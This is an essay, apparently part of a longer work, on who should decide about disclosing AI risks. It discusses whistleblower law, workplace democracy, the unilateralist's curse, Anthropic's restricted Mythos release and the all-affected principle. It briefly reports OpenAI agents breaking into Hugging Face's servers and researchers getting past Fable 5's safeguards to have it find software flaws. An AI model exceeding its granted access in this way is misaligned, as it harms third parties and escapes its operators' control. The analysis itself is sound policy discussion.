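Employees who can't get permission to speak have long wanted a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. In 2024, 13 people, including current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published an open letter. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees of AI companies are "among the few people who can hold them accountable", as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports. They also objected, in the full text printed by VentureBeat, that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. They wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and accepted that once it existed, staff should use it before going public.

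California has since met part of this request. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger. As passed, the act covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

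The list leaves out independent evaluators, other companies, journalists and the public. This act would therefore protect a safety researcher with a qualifying concern more clearly for telling the attorney general than for telling METR, even if the company had invited METR to investigate. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further for the breaches of European law it covers. It protects a person who goes public if the authorities fail to act on a report, or if the person has good reason to think the danger to the public is imminent.

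None of this clearly helps the three researchers. They say that they were doing their jobs and do not claim to have made a protected report to a government, so their dispute with OpenAI is mainly about what those jobs allowed.

### Giving employees a vote

William Chan, who teaches AI ethics at Cambridge, would address their weak position by giving employees more power. *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (2026) examines proposals to let the general public take part in developing AI and in companies' internal oversight of it. Chan compares employees with outsiders on four possible grounds for inclusion:

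1. Their interests are at stake. This is true of both groups, and for widely used AI it may be true of nearly everyone.
2. They share enough culture and purpose to understand one another. Chan thinks employees do and outsiders generally don't, so outsiders are more likely to vote in their own interests.
3. They are subject to the organisation's authority. Employees must obey managers or risk their careers, while outsiders are free to ignore a manager's orders.
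4. Including them improves decisions or teaches them something. Chan doubts that this requires giving outsiders equal power, since a company can invite their comments and they can learn about AI elsewhere.

Outsiders deserve some voice, but not a vote equal to that of employees. Chan thinks the debate about including them has distracted people from the more serious problem that managers can overrule or dismiss staff who raise ethical concerns. The remedy would be workplace democracy, which could range from elected worker representatives to worker ownership of the firm.

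Giving employees a say would have been useful at OpenAI before October 2026. Staff could have helped write the rules on contact with evaluators, and an elected panel could have heard both sides before the company dismissed anyone. Employees have a strong claim to a say in such matters because they have to follow the rules and can lose their jobs for breaking them.

Employees' claim to a say is much weaker when a decision puts other people at risk. Hugging Face's staff did not work under OpenAI's managers or alongside its employees, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Working under those managers gave OpenAI's employees no special right to accept that risk for Hugging Face.

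Solidarity also doesn't stop people from voting in their own interests. Suppose that releasing a model would raise the value of 5,000 employees' shares by $100,000 each and cost 100 million outsiders $20 each. The employees would gain $500 million and the outsiders would lose $2 billion. The employees could fully understand these figures and trust one another, and still vote unanimously for release. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess, and the same reasoning counts against leaving such a decision to employees who own shares.

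Chan recognises that a democratic workforce might unanimously support a harmful practice, and that its unanimity would make the practice look more legitimate. As a safeguard, Chan proposes that a democratic state control technology companies. But officials can't restrain a practice they don't know about, so they depend on disclosures from evaluators or employees, including some that most of the workforce might have wanted to prevent.

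### Ellsberg and the benefits of acting alone

The same difficulty arises for the principle of conformity, which would probably have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers if only the people with access had a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest giving the vote to a wider group. That works in Ellsberg's case but could weaken the principle in others, because anyone who wants to leak something can imagine a group that would approve. The reason for choosing the group therefore can't depend on how it would vote. Ellsberg had such a reason, since the officials were fighting a war in the name of American citizens, who could not hold them to account for it without knowing how it was going. Many of the insiders who stayed silent also had their own conduct to hide, as a commenter on LessWrong points out, so their silence was poor evidence about the common good.

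An employee of an AI company can't simply use this reason, because the company's managers aren't elected by the public. They answer to a board and, for some risks, to the state. An employee who distrusts them therefore has good reason to approach a board committee or a regulator first, and a stronger case for going public if both fail to act. The signatories of the 2024 letter proposed something similar. The case for going public is also stronger for evidence of misconduct than for a dangerous method, which a regulator can investigate without making it available to everyone else.

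*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, the LessWrong post that commenter was replying to, defends acting alone more generally. It relies mainly on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues, who write that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have done more good than harm in the past. Much progress began with dissenters existing institutions tried to suppress. People already have many reasons not to act alone, including loyalty, the wish to agree with a group, and fear of losing money, promotion or liberty. If these reasons hold back too many good initiatives, the curse may bring the total closer to the right level.

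The model of well-meaning agents can show when this would happen. Suppose fear of punishment makes employees disclose something only if they estimate its value at more than 2, instead of more than 0. As before, the true value is either −1 or +1, and the errors in their estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 1. A harmful disclosure then requires an error above 3, and a beneficial one an error above 1.

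| Employees able to disclose | Somebody makes a harmful disclosure | Somebody makes a beneficial disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 57.8% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 96.8% |
| 200 | 23.7% | Almost 100% |

With one frightened employee, the public usually doesn't learn something it should know. With twenty, the chance of wrongly disclosing and the chance of wrongly staying silent are each about 3%, which is as good as a majority vote among five people who are not afraid. The curse is useful here because it offsets the fear. With 200, harmful disclosure becomes a serious risk, and the additional employees bring almost no further benefit.

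The post's historical examples support it less well than these figures do. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman defied authorities who did not care about the good of the people they persecuted, whereas the model concerns people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, is famous for not raising an alarm. And people who acted alone are more likely to become heroes if they were right, so a list of heroes doesn't show how often such people are right.

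The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, arguing that people there already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The Brown students published their copy of GPT-2 for what they saw as the common good, which is evidence against applying that reasoning to risky research in general. Their model did little harm, but good intentions would not have made a more dangerous one safer.

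Researchers who fear dismissal are less likely to publish a dangerous method, but also less likely to report misconduct. Whistleblower law can protect reports to an authority while keeping the penalties for publishing the method. It could be extended to protect reports to vetted evaluators, who understand the evidence and have already agreed to limits on what they publish.

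## Claude Mythos Preview: whether everyone affected should have a say

Releasing a dangerous AI model could expose almost everyone who depends on a computer to harm, whereas telling a vetted evaluator about it exposes few other people. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access so that they could repair their software before rival developers built something similar. The decision affected people all over the world, almost none of whom had a say in it.

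### Who received the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

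Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

Anthropic described only flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a text describing the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. This meant the company could later prove what it had known in April without helping attackers in the meantime. The announcement was still a disclosure, because rivals and criminals could learn from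 it that an AI model could find such flaws.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries and gave a clearer criterion. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic thus treated the number of people at risk as a reason to give an organisation the model, and relied on the organisation to protect them. The organisation and the people at risk usually have the same interests, but a software vendor may prefer to keep quiet about a flaw that its customers would want to know about.

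### Requests and objections

The US government wanted Mythos while it was fighting Anthropic in court. In February President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to give the military unconditional use of it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that some agencies were asking for Mythos by mid-April. A source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, already had it. British officials had access through their country's AI Security Institute.

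Anthropic then proposed to add about 70 companies, and the White House objected. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that officials raised security concerns and worried that the added companies would use computing power the government needed. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint." The security concerns had some basis, because Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to the model.

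European officials had to wait longer for access. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reported that Anthropic did not attend a European Parliament session on Mythos on 6 May, citing short notice, and that the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak called its absence "extremely worrying". Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that European Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access. A few days later, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

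Makers of operational technology, the equipment and software that run facilities such as power stations and waterworks, also felt overlooked. They complained that the first group favoured large technology and finance firms and left out systems that hackers often attack, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). The June expansion added power and water companies, which suggests that the complaint was fair.

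The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presented free access for open-source maintainers as a main purpose of the project. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), he recalls that he accepted an offer of access, signed a contract and waited for weeks. Eventually somebody else ran Mythos on curl and sent him the results. He did not much mind, since he mainly wanted the scan. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that in the autumn curl joined a service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects on its own machines.

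Most of these people wanted to use the model or have somebody use it for them, and did not demand a right to decide who else could have it. The White House came closest to claiming a veto, but it was also a customer worried about its own supply, so it was not a neutral representative of the public.

### How large the capability was

Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two abilities an attacker needs, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

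The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic and its partners had also started spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The British institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

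If earlier models could already find the flaws, restricting Mythos did less to keep the flaws secret than the April announcement implied. The restriction was easier to justify for exploits, where Mythos was well ahead. Either way, the benefit was temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so it was deciding who should get a head start.

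### From selected users to blocked requests

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems checked for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and passed them to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had fewer of these restrictions and was at first available only to Glasswing partners.

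Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that this order did not follow a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

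The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of the launch partners, could get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The controls ended after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

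| 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | Anthropic starts to admit about 150 more |
| 9 June | Everyone (Fable 5) and Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Nobody (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) |
| 26 June | Some US organisations, with government approval (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | Everyone again (Fable 5) |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |

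Fable made the choice of users less important, because strangers could get most of the model's benefits without its most dangerous abilities. Someone still had to decide which requests were too dangerous and how often to refuse harmless ones. Anthropic made that decision at first, and the US government changed it in June. Customers abroad lost a product because of a decision by a government they could not vote for, which raises the separate question of who may have authority over whom.

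### The case for asking everyone affected

The all-affected principle is a modern form of the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about democracy, that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because without one they are subject to forces they can't control.

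Anthropic reported that Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used by billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Most of the people at risk have never heard of wolfSSL. They could not have protected themselves by choosing another product or complaining to Anthropic, so a right to take part in the decision might have been their only protection.

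Withholding the model also affected people who had no say. A utility outside the project had to wait for repairs that better-connected utilities could start in April. Some people would bear a risk that others had chosen for them whether Anthropic released, restricted or deleted the model.

### Why the electorate grows to include the world

It is hard to give everyone affected a vote because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, as Goodin points out in his 2007 article *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. Suppose a vote will settle whether Anthropic releases Mythos to everyone or deletes it. If Anthropic releases the model and a thief uses it to empty a Lagos shopkeeper's account, the decision affected her and she should have had a vote. If Anthropic deletes it, she carries on as before and seems to have had no claim to a vote. The organisers would have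 to know the result before they could list the voters, but the result may depend on who is on the list.

Restricting the vote to people the decision will probably affect doesn't solve this, because the probability of each result also depends on who votes. Goodin concludes that the principle must cover everyone the decision could possibly affect. He applies the same reasoning to the agenda. Whoever offered the choice between release and deletion could have offered another option, such as selling the model to governments, which would have affected other people. Once every possible option on every possible agenda counts, nearly everyone in the world has a claim to vote on nearly everything. Goodin accepts this as an ideal. Where it can't be achieved, he considers substitutes such as making a group compensate the outsiders it harms.

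This argument has a partial answer. Once the options are fixed, a person is affected if some of them would leave her better off than others, whichever one wins. The shopkeeper is at greater risk if Anthropic releases the model than if the company deletes it, and the organisers can establish this before the vote. This removes the circularity, but it hardly shortens the list of affected people, because nearly everybody's money, medical records or water supply depends on software. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the options.

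Goodin returns to the subject in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, a chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). He argues that voting with one's neighbours used to make sense because people interacted most often, deeply and predictably with those who lived nearby. Distance was only a stand-in for these things, and it has become a poor one. It is almost useless for software, because a flaw in Linux exposes a server in Seoul as much as one in San Francisco.

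He adds that the principle settles only who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote. Other principles determine which matters those are. One can therefore agree that the whole world had a claim in the Mythos case and still deny that a company's choice of first users should be put to a vote. For the same reason, the principle alone can't show that Anthropic acted unilaterally. A critic has to argue separately that the choice was a public matter, which is fairly easy when a mistake could shut down hospitals.

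### A less demanding version

Archon Fung, a political theorist at Harvard, defends a version of this idea that doesn't require a worldwide vote. He argues that people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if it regularly or deeply affects their important interests. This excludes people with trivial or remote stakes. The test also applies to the organisation rather than to each decision, so nobody would have to define a new electorate every time Anthropic trained a model. People could also have influence in ways other than voting, such as hearings, regulation, and consultation with panels of ordinary citizens.

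Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) similarly answers the charge that the principle is unworkable. Warren treats it as a claim about whom justice requires us to include, based on people's essential interests in developing themselves and running their own lives, and not as a plan for organising politics. The difficulty of holding a global election therefore doesn't refute it.

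These versions are much easier to accept, but they no longer specify whose approval a disclosure needs, since Anthropic could consult everyone and still decide alone. Fung's version supports a right to be heard, and perhaps a right to have a legislature set the rules for AI companies, but it doesn't by itself justify letting the public veto a release.

The political philosopher Andreas Bengtson objects that people's claim to a say rests fundamentally on how they are related to one another, not on whether they are affected. His argument starts from relational egalitarianism, the view that justice is about living together as equals. Suppose a maintainer who works with Anthropic and a farmer who has never dealt with it would suffer equally from a cyberattack. Under the all-affected principle they have the same claim, but on a relational view it also matters whether either of them has a relationship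 with the company that ought to be one of equals.

Defenders of the all-affected principle can reply that a company able to expose the farmer to ruin already stands in such a relationship with him, since he lives at its mercy. That seems plausible for Mythos, so the two views would include many of the same people. They would still explain the farmer's complaint differently. Under the all-affected principle, he is wronged because nobody protected his interests, while on the other view he is wronged because the company had power over him without having to answer to him, even if it used that power well.

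### Votes in proportion to stakes

A worldwide electorate seems absurd partly because we imagine everyone having an equal vote. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. On their view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal.

Suppose 100 people vote on whether to disclose a method for finding software flaws. Ten of them maintain software and would each gain 12 units of well-being because they could repair it sooner. The other 90 would each lose 1 unit because their risk of attack would rise slightly. If everyone votes for their own interests and each vote counts equally, disclosure loses 90 to 10. If each vote is instead weighted by how much the voter would gain or lose, disclosure wins 120 to 90.

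Disclosure passes exactly when total gains exceed total losses, whatever the numbers. Let d be what a person gains from disclosure, negative if they lose. Each person's vote is weighted by the absolute value of d, and they vote in favour if d is positive and against if it is negative. Votes in favour minus votes against therefore equal the sum of everyone's d, which here is 120 − 90 = +30.

Proportional votes also make Goodin's conclusion less alarming. Someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000 units has an expected loss of 0.1 units, and so gets a tenth of the vote of someone certain to lose 1 unit. Many small stakes can still outweigh a large one. If a company stood to gain a million units from a release and 100 million people each expected to lose 0.02 units, those people would outvote the company two to one.

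Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects them, not on their weight in other decisions. A maintainer who had a large say over Mythos in April would therefore not have to accept a smaller one over Fable in June. This rule fits the principle better than giving everyone the same number of votes to spread over many decisions, because some people are affected more often than others. It also means that someone with a lot at stake in every decision would always have a lot of power.

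Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny have objected that unequal votes would stop people from relating to one another as equals. Bengtson disagrees, arguing that people can still do so when their votes differ in weight. This seems right when the weights change from one decision to the next and everyone can see why. A permanent class of people with heavier votes would be harder to reconcile with equality.

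A more serious objection is that the weighted vote exposes the 90 people who lose to a risk for the maintainers' benefit and gives them nothing in return. The maintainers could pay each of them 1 unit, at a cost of 9 units per maintainer, and still come out 3 ahead. Nobody would then be worse off, and even a head count might favor the maintainers. The weighted result shows that a fair bargain is possible, but it doesn't oblige the losers to accept the risk without one. Arranging the payment would be difficult because nobody knows beforehand whom an attack will hit.

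The rule also assumes that people vote for their own interests. In the unilateralist's curse, everyone is trying to estimate what is best for all, so giving more weight to the votes of those with more at stake would make sense only if they were also better judges. Some would be, since a maintainer knows more about software than most people, but being frightened doesn't make a patient a better judge of an exploit.

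### Who measures the stakes

Changing the figures slightly changes the result of the weighted vote but not of the head count.

| Gain for each of the 10 | Loss for each of the 90 | Head count | Stake-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 90 to 10 against | 120 to 90 in favour |
| 9 | 1 | 90 to 10 against | 90 to 90, a tie |
| 8 | 1 | 90 to 10 against | 90 to 80 against |
| 12 | 1.5 | 90 to 10 against | 135 to 120 against |

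If the maintainers really gain 8 but persuade someone that they gain 12, they win a vote they should lose. Whoever measures the stakes can therefore decide the outcome without voting.

Letting people report their own stakes would reward exaggeration. To prevent this, the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971 that a voter who changes the result should pay for the net loss this causes everyone else. Suppose one of the 90 claims a stake of 32 instead of 1. The total against disclosure rises to 121, and disclosure fails. The other 99 people would have gained 120 and lost 89, so the liar owes 31 for avoiding a loss of 1. Few people would lie on those terms. But if two of the 90 each claim a stake of 33, the total against is 154, and disclosure would fail even if either of them dropped out. Neither changes the result alone, so together they block disclosure without paying anything.

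A monetary charge would also be harder on the poor. Measuring the stakes in money would likewise understate how much they could be hurt. JPMorganChase could lose more dollars in an attack than a thousand pensioners, but the pensioners might lose everything they have.

In practice Anthropic measured the stakes itself. Its figure of 100 million people is an estimate of how many an attack might reach, which is a reasonable start but leaves out how badly they would be hurt. The company knew more than anyone else about what Mythos could do, but it also had a commercial interest, since partners would pay for the model once their free credits ran out. The makers of operational technology also had reason to think Anthropic had misjudged their importance at first. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. Such a body could at least publish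 its estimates and hear complaints about them before choosing the next partners, though somebody would still have to appoint it.

### People who are not yet born

Some effects of a release may last long enough to reach people not yet born, who can't be consulted. If they count as affected, every decision with distant consequences seems to violate the principle that everyone affected should have a say. Tännsjö denies this in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, arguing that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now.

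A well-known argument, which Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem, supports this odd-sounding claim. Who is born depends on which people have children together and exactly when, so a large enough change in events will eventually lead to different people being born. If a release in 2026 leaves the world poorer in 2150, the people alive then would probably never have existed without the release. They can't say it made them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so in one sense it didn't affect them.

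Tännsjö thinks this helps the principle, because leaving distant generations out of a vote then doesn't violate it. But it also means the principle doesn't protect those generations. Causing a disaster in 2150 would be wrong whoever was alive to suffer it, so anyone who accepts Tännsjö's argument needs another reason to avoid causing one. A duty to consider the welfare of whoever lives later would provide that reason without requiring anyone to vote.

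Most of what Mythos could do to people would happen within months or years, before the population had time to change much, so children are a more pressing case than people not yet born. They will live with the results longer than anyone else, and almost no electorate includes them. Parents can speak for them up to a point, but anyone who weights votes by how much is at stake for each person would have to decide whether a parent of four gets extra weight.

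### Whether attackers may be left out

What AI companies disclose also affects criminals. A hacker who could use Mythos would profit from its release, and would lose a livelihood if the partners repaired every flaw first. The all-affected principle, taken literally, gives hackers a vote, and a proportional version could give that vote a lot of weight.

Who gets a vote can decide the result. Suppose three of the ten people who would gain from disclosure are thieves. With their votes, disclosure wins by 120 to 90. Without them, it loses by 90 to 84. The organisers can't justify leaving thieves out by saying they are on the wrong side, because the vote is supposed to settle which side is right.

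Would-be thieves can be left out without assuming the answer. Valentini notes that supporters of the principle usually apply it only within the limits of people's rights. She borrows an example from Robert Nozick: a woman's rejected suitors may care deeply about whom she marries, but they get no say, because the choice is hers. Similarly, she says, the police may keep an intruder out of someone's flat even though he had no part in that decision. Bank customers likewise have a right not to be robbed, which exists before any vote on Mythos. A thief's hope of robbing them therefore carries no weight, whether it would lead him to vote for disclosure or for secrecy.

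However, it excludes only one interest, and the person's other interests still count. The thief also has a bank account and may need a hospital. If each of the three would lose 1 unit as an ordinary computer user, each should have that much say against disclosure, and disclosure then loses by 93 to 84.

The argument is weaker when people disagree about the rights. The NSA reportedly had Mythos, and a foreign official whose messages the agency reads might well call it an attacker. American officials would answer that they are protecting their country. A dissident who breaks into a censor's computers has a better claim to a say than a thief does, though the censor's government would disagree. Anyone who excludes attackers in such cases is taking a side in a political dispute, and should say so and give reasons instead of treating the exclusion as a technical matter.

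Anthropic could avoid most of this difficulty because it was deciding who should use the model, not who should vote on its use. People can have a say in AI policy without being given access to a model. A company can therefore refuse an applicant who would probably misuse the model without judging whether that person deserves a say. Anthropic used its security requirements to screen applicants in this way.

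### Whether any one principle can decide

Valentini thinks the search for a single principle is a mistake. She tests the all-affected principle against her own experience as an Italian living in Britain in 2016, when she could not vote in either the referendum on leaving the European Union or the American presidential election. Her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more, even though the American election probably affected her more, since she could move away from Britain but nobody could escape the effects of an American presidency.

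She gives two reasons. EU citizens had settled in Britain on the understanding that they would keep certain rights, and the referendum could change those terms without their say. It would also have been feasible to let long-term residents vote, whereas nobody could have organised an American election for the whole world. She argues that if it was impossible to include her, the United States did not wrong her by leaving her out.

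Being unable to ask the people it puts at risk may not excuse a company as much as this, and may be a reason to take less risk on their behalf. Valentini partly allows for this, since she thinks decision-makers should almost always consider the interests of those affected, even if they have no vote. Her approach also requires more judgment than a single principle does, so a company could favour whichever consideration suited it.

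It still explains the complaints about Mythos better than a demand for universal consent does. Nobody could have held a worldwide vote in April 2026, and a long public debate would have used up much of the defenders' head start. But Anthropic could have briefed ENISA and the makers of power and water equipment in the first weeks, as it briefed American officials. Those complaints stand even if the shopkeeper in Lagos had no right to a vote, because the utilities and agencies she depended on had a claim to hear about the danger as early as their American counterparts did.

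## Weaknesses in encryption, 2026: whom a government can speak for

In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners, who have no vote in American elections, from Anthropic's newest models. By December it was also helping to decide how much the world should learn about weaknesses that AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found in widely used encryption. The companies reported the weaknesses to American officials but kept the methods from the public. People everywhere rely on encryption to bank and send messages, and it isn't obvious that a government can give approval on behalf of people it doesn't govern.

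### Three findings and who heard of them first

In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a contest held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian encryption standards. NIST wanted signatures that would withstand future quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, after experts had missed it in two years of review. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK now takes about 2^38 steps instead of 2^64, or 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect anything.

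Anthropic gave the attack to HAWK's designers in June, four to eight weeks before publishing it on 28 July. It also asked academics to check its results and sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the designers could have stopped publication. They had little reason to expect a veto, since people enter NIST's contest knowing that strangers will try to break their designs. A veto would have achieved little anyway, because a separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

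On 16 November Anthropic shared drafts of four more papers with outside cryptographers and the US government. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, it published them two weeks later. The papers concern lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind NIST's new post-quantum standards. One describes a quantum attack that is faster than earlier methods only in theory. Against the versions people use, it is far slower than known attacks, which are themselves hopeless. The other three papers strengthen confidence in a slower kind of lattice encryption.

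Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

| | HAWK | Lattices | Encryption in use |
|---|---|---|---|
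| Known to have heard early | HAWK's authors, academics, industry partners, the US government | Outside cryptographers, the US government | The US government, British officials, the internet company Cloudflare |
| Time before publication | Four to eight weeks for the authors | Two weeks | Methods still secret |
| What the public received | The attack, with working code | Four papers | Advice to change encryption |
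| Who had to act | HAWK's designers | Researchers checking the standards | Nearly every organisation with a computer |

For HAWK and the lattice papers, Anthropic could tell almost everyone who needed to respond, but it couldn't do that for encryption already in use. No designer can repair a flaw in the underlying mathematics, so every organisation that relies on the encryption has to replace it, and telling all of them would amount to publishing the flaw. A government can get many organisations to switch without explaining exactly why. That is a good reason to tell a government about such a flaw, but a weaker reason to let that government decide what everyone else may know.

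In July, Anthropic wrote that deciding how to respond to a break with immediate effects would require input from academia, government and industry. The December announcement describes close consultation with the government but names no outside cryptographer who has examined the findings.

### What officials told everyone else

On 2 December the NSA advised owners of classified American systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

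The NSA also published a list of encryption methods to remove, without saying that anyone had broken them. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the list with the agency's usual advice and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Even Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, found the advisory frustrating to interpret. His inference may be wrong, but attackers could read the same list, and it probably gave them a hint about where to look while most defenders were still guessing.

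NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results Anthropic had reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that this assurance seems to concern only the published lattice papers. NIST had not said which older standards were vulnerable. Two days later the companies said that the withheld weaknesses didn't affect the new standards either.

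Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The NCSC issued its own advice to act urgently. British officials could therefore vouch for the finding to the British public, but they apparently had no control over what the public could learn about it.

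Soghoian, a security and privacy expert, understands that the specialists who know the details are "sworn to secrecy" and would lose access to further information if they spoke. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government. He worries that frightened organisations will replace their encryption too hastily and break important systems. His complaint is mainly that defenders lack information. He could be right that they need to know what they are defending against even if nobody owed cryptographers a veto.

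Some foreign researchers may have a more serious grievance. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on two anonymous sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold American security clearances for such sensitive work. It also wanted a first look at significant findings. One source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work if it were classified. УНН's *Европу беспокоит возможный контроль США над шифрованием из-за ИИ* (2026), a Ukrainian agency's summary of a Politico story, describes European experts' fear of depending on American intelligence.

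OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when". In 2019, OpenAI consulted outsiders about GPT-2 but kept the decision for itself.

### Who sits on the review group

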